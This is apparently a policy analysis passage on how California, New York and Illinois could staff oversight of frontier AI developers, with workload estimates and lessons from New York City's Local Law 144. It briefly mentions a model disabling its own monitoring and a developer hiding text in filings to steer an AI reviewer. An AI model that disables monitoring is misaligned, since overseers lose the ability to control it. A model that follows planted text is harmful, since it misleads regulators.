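The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. Many of them promote AI research and adoption, so only some supervise frontier models. The Commission set aside about €9 million for contractors to help assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to models the panel considers dangerous.

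The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best comparison for judging technical capacity. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of about £66 million a year, and it advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. AISI does research and tests models that developers choose to share, but it cannot penalise anyone. California can sue developers but has little capacity to test their models.

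| Body | Staff and money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 posts, $618,000 a year (proposed) | State taxpayers |
| California Attorney General | 8 posts, $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year (proposed) | State taxpayers |
| New York's office | Unclear | Large developers |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Unclear | Fees on large developers |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | EU budget |
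| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year in 2025 | UK taxpayers |

AISI receives roughly £660,000 for each technical employee, but that also covers computing, research grants and other staff. California's proposed budget is about $280,000 a post. A state that hired testers on the same budget per post would have little left for the computing power they need.

### An illustrative workload

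How many people a state needs depends mainly on how often developers release models and whether the state tests the models itself. The following estimate rests on assumed numbers throughout. Suppose there are six large developers and each releases six new or substantially modified models a year. In a year they would produce

36 transparency reports + 24 internal-use summaries + 6 frameworks + 10 framework revisions = 76 documents.

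The 24 summaries assume that every developer reports every three months, the default interval that Cal OES gives on its website. If an official needs two weeks for each document, and works 46 weeks a year after holidays and training, then

76 × 2 = 152 staff-weeks, and 152 ÷ 46 ≈ 3.3 posts.

Now suppose the state also repeats the developer's main safety tests on every release, at eight staff-weeks each:

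36 × 8 = 288 staff-weeks, and 288 ÷ 46 ≈ 6.3 posts.

The total is 440 staff-weeks, or about 9.6 posts. Frameworks, revisions and summaries take 80 of those staff-weeks, regardless of how many models the developers release. If each developer releases r models a year, the total is 60r + 80 staff-weeks.

| Releases per developer each year | Posts to read documents | Posts to retest releases | Total posts |
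|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| 17 (one about every three weeks) | 6.2 | 17.7 | 23.9 |

Reading is affordable even at a fast pace, but retesting soon becomes the larger cost. At AISI's funding per technical employee, the 6.3 posts in the middle case would cost almost £4.2 million a year, well above California's whole proposed budget for SB 53.

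California's ten posts roughly match the estimate of 9.6, but the people in them could not do all this work, because lawyers and legal secretaries cannot rerun a hacking test. The emergency office has two posts, and its 24 summaries alone would take 48 staff-weeks, slightly more than one person's working year. If wider reporting rules brought in 400 short incident reports a year, as in the earlier estimate, and each took half a day, they would take another 40 staff-weeks, leaving almost no time to run the portal or write the yearly report.

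The figure of two weeks per document is a guess. Some system cards run to more than 200 pages, while a small revision to a framework might take an afternoon to read. Reading would need 1.7 posts at one week per document and 6.6 at four weeks.

Investigations would take additional staff time. Reviewing the agents' 70,000 messages and files from the July breach, at two minutes each, would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The Attorney General's staff will face a similar volume of evidence if the lawsuit against OpenAI reaches discovery.

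The estimate leaves out computing costs, which depend partly on the access a state can negotiate. Goyal and colleagues found that extra data can partly replace access in some tests, so a state that could only send questions to a model might need a bigger budget for queries than one that could examine the model's internals.

### What happened when New York City waited for complaints

An understaffed office may wait for complaints instead of reviewing documents, as New York City did with Local Law 144. The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Penalties start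 at $500 and go up to $1,500 for each later violation.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in its decisions for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer was exempt or broke the law.

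The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in two years, partly because the city's telephone helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. Job applicants also seldom know that software rejected them, so few would have thought to call.

The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those might turn out to be lawful, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few close calls. It suggests that staff who look for violations can miss them if they aren't trained to recognise them.

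Frontier AI is easier to oversee in one respect. An official could check every large frontier developer's website in a day, whereas New York City has thousands of employers. Complaints are probably even less useful than they are in New York, though. A rejected job applicant at least knows about the rejection, but almost nobody outside a developer would know that it had skipped a test or that its model had disabled monitoring. California could therefore infer very little about compliance from a year without complaints.

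Local Law 144 also shows the problem with letting companies decide whether a duty applies to them. A frontier developer makes a similar decision each time it judges whether a model is "substantially modified". An official can challenge that judgement only after noticing that the model changed and that no report followed, which requires routinely checking releases against published reports.

### Deciding what to review first

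Ziosi and colleagues say California must decide at the start how to sort incident information, which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be, because these choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. On capacity, they want California to build up the wider system of evaluators and verification methods, and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. An office that spends all its time on routine filings would struggle to do that.

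An official who receives an incident report first needs to know whether the harm is continuing, which is one of the questions Arnold and Llerena ask about the Hugging Face breach. They also want governments to be able to warn companies that use software with a newly discovered flaw. The official could put reports of continuing harm first, then reports of flaws that affect other companies, then everything else. A developer's four-item report under SB 53 may not contain enough information to rank it this way, so the official might have to call the developer.

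Sorting would also cut the work on model releases. In the estimate's middle case, officials could give every transparency report a one-day check for missing items, read only a third of the reports in full, and retest a quarter of the releases. They would still read all the frameworks, revisions and summaries.

| Task | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, revisions and summaries (40 documents) | 80 |
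| One-day check of 36 transparency reports | 7 |
| Full reading of 12 transparency reports | 24 |
| Retesting 9 releases | 72 |
| Total | 183 |

The workload falls from 440 staff-weeks to 183, or about 4.0 posts, but officials will miss things. If developers had misreported the results for 2 of the 36 releases, officials retesting 9 at random would have about a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two. They could improve their chances by concentrating on models that moved up a capability tier or lost a safeguard. But some of the choices should stay random, since a developer that knew which releases officials always skip could take less care with those.

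### Paying for and finding more people

California pays for SB 53 from its General Fund, so AI oversight competes for money with courts, schools and wildfire prevention. New York and Illinois avoid this by charging fees. If New York's office cost $3 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay $500,000 a year, which is less than OpenAI takes in every seven minutes at its August revenue rate.

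An office funded by only six companies depends on how well each of them does. If one dropped out, the others' shares would rise by 20%, which would give them a reason to press for a smaller office. Still, a company can replace a private auditor whose findings it dislikes, but it cannot withhold a statutory fee for that reason. Legislators should avoid charging by the release, because a fee for each transparency report would give developers another reason to decide that an update was not a substantial modification.

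California could also use the fund that receives penalties from unfair-competition cases. That fund supports the Department of Justice's four posts for enforcing a different AI law, on labelling AI-generated content. But penalties are an unreliable way to pay salaries, and an office that depended on them might favour cases that bring in money over cases that change how developers work.

California, New York and Illinois will receive much the same documents about the same models, so they could share one evaluation team. In the middle case, reading everything separately would take the three states 3 × 152 = 456 staff-weeks a year. A shared team could do it in 152 staff-weeks, saving about 6.6 posts, or about 19 with retesting. State financial regulators already do something similar for companies that transfer money. When many states license the same company, one group of examiners visits it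 and each state uses the findings.

Confidentiality is the obstacle to a team shared by the three states. California may be unable to share the internal-use summaries it receives, and Arnold and Llerena criticise Illinois for similar limits. The team could begin with public documents and models that anyone can buy access to. Each Attorney General would still have to prove a violation of their own state's law, and a mistake by the team would mislead all three states.

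A state could borrow expertise from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal Department of Commerce, which already tests frontier models. A federal programme allows the Center's staff to work temporarily for a state government. Arnold and Llerena also point to AISI as a source of trusted advice, and to Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which lets European authorities share information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether a single American state could sign one.

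Developers give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily. If California borrowed AISI's results and they started to appear in lawsuits there, developers might share less, and both governments would then know less than before. A state would do better to ask AISI how to run a test than to ask for its results on a particular company. Federal help also depends on politics, and the Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws.

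Companies, universities and nonprofits could lend staff to a state on secondments of a year or two. This is the quickest way to get people who have recently worked on frontier models, few of whom would accept a permanent government salary. The career moves among Carnegie's contributors show that the pool of such people is small. An engineer on loan from one developer would see its rivals' confidential assessments and might soften a finding against a future employer.

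Barring secondees from their own company's files only partly solves the problem, because they could still see rivals' files, which their employer would most like to see. Academics and nonprofit researchers are a safer choice for confidential work. Company engineers could still train officials or help design tests without seeing any filings. A waiting period before a secondee could join another developer would help, but it would also make the job harder to fill.

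A language model could check whether a transparency report covers every item SB 53 requires and list the changes between two versions of a framework. If this halved the time spent on each document, the middle case would need about 1.7 fewer posts, though it would help little with retesting.

The accuracy of automated review is a concern. In Zhu's study of framework revisions, Claude did the first round of coding, and later checks considerably reduced the number of changes counted as silent. Software can help identify what to examine, but a person should check any finding that might lead to an accusation.

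If the state uses one developer's model to judge that developer or its rivals, it creates a conflict of interest, and uploading confidential summaries to a company's service could expose them. Running an openly available model on the state's own computers would largely avoid both problems. A developer could also hide text in a filing to steer the software towards a favourable summary, so officials should sometimes read documents that the software has passed as complete.

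### Leaving the work to a federal body

Some people think states should not build this capacity at all. Arnold and Llerena partly agree. They expect the federal government to be the central actor on national security, and write that states will often lack "the resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" for it. Federal officials can see classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. With a single national office, three states would also not have to hire from the same small group of experts, and developers would not have to answer the same questions three times.

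No federal office is currently responsible for enforcing transparency by frontier AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with developers, but it can't make a company publish a framework or penalise one that breaks its own. The center's priorities can also change quickly. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new mission. If states stopped regulating now, no American regulator would be responsible for checking whether a developer had run the tests it promised.

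Arnold and Llerena want states to stay involved, hire staff, use outside assessors and pass what they learn to federal agencies that can act on it. Ziosi and colleagues see California's law partly as a trial that could give Congress evidence for a national one.

Much of the state's work needs little national-security expertise. Two or three careful officials could check that every release has a report, save each version of each framework, and compare the dates on test records once the Attorney General has subpoenaed them. But testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon takes specialists, secure facilities and sometimes classified information. A state with ten posts should probably leave that to federal testers as long as they share their conclusions.
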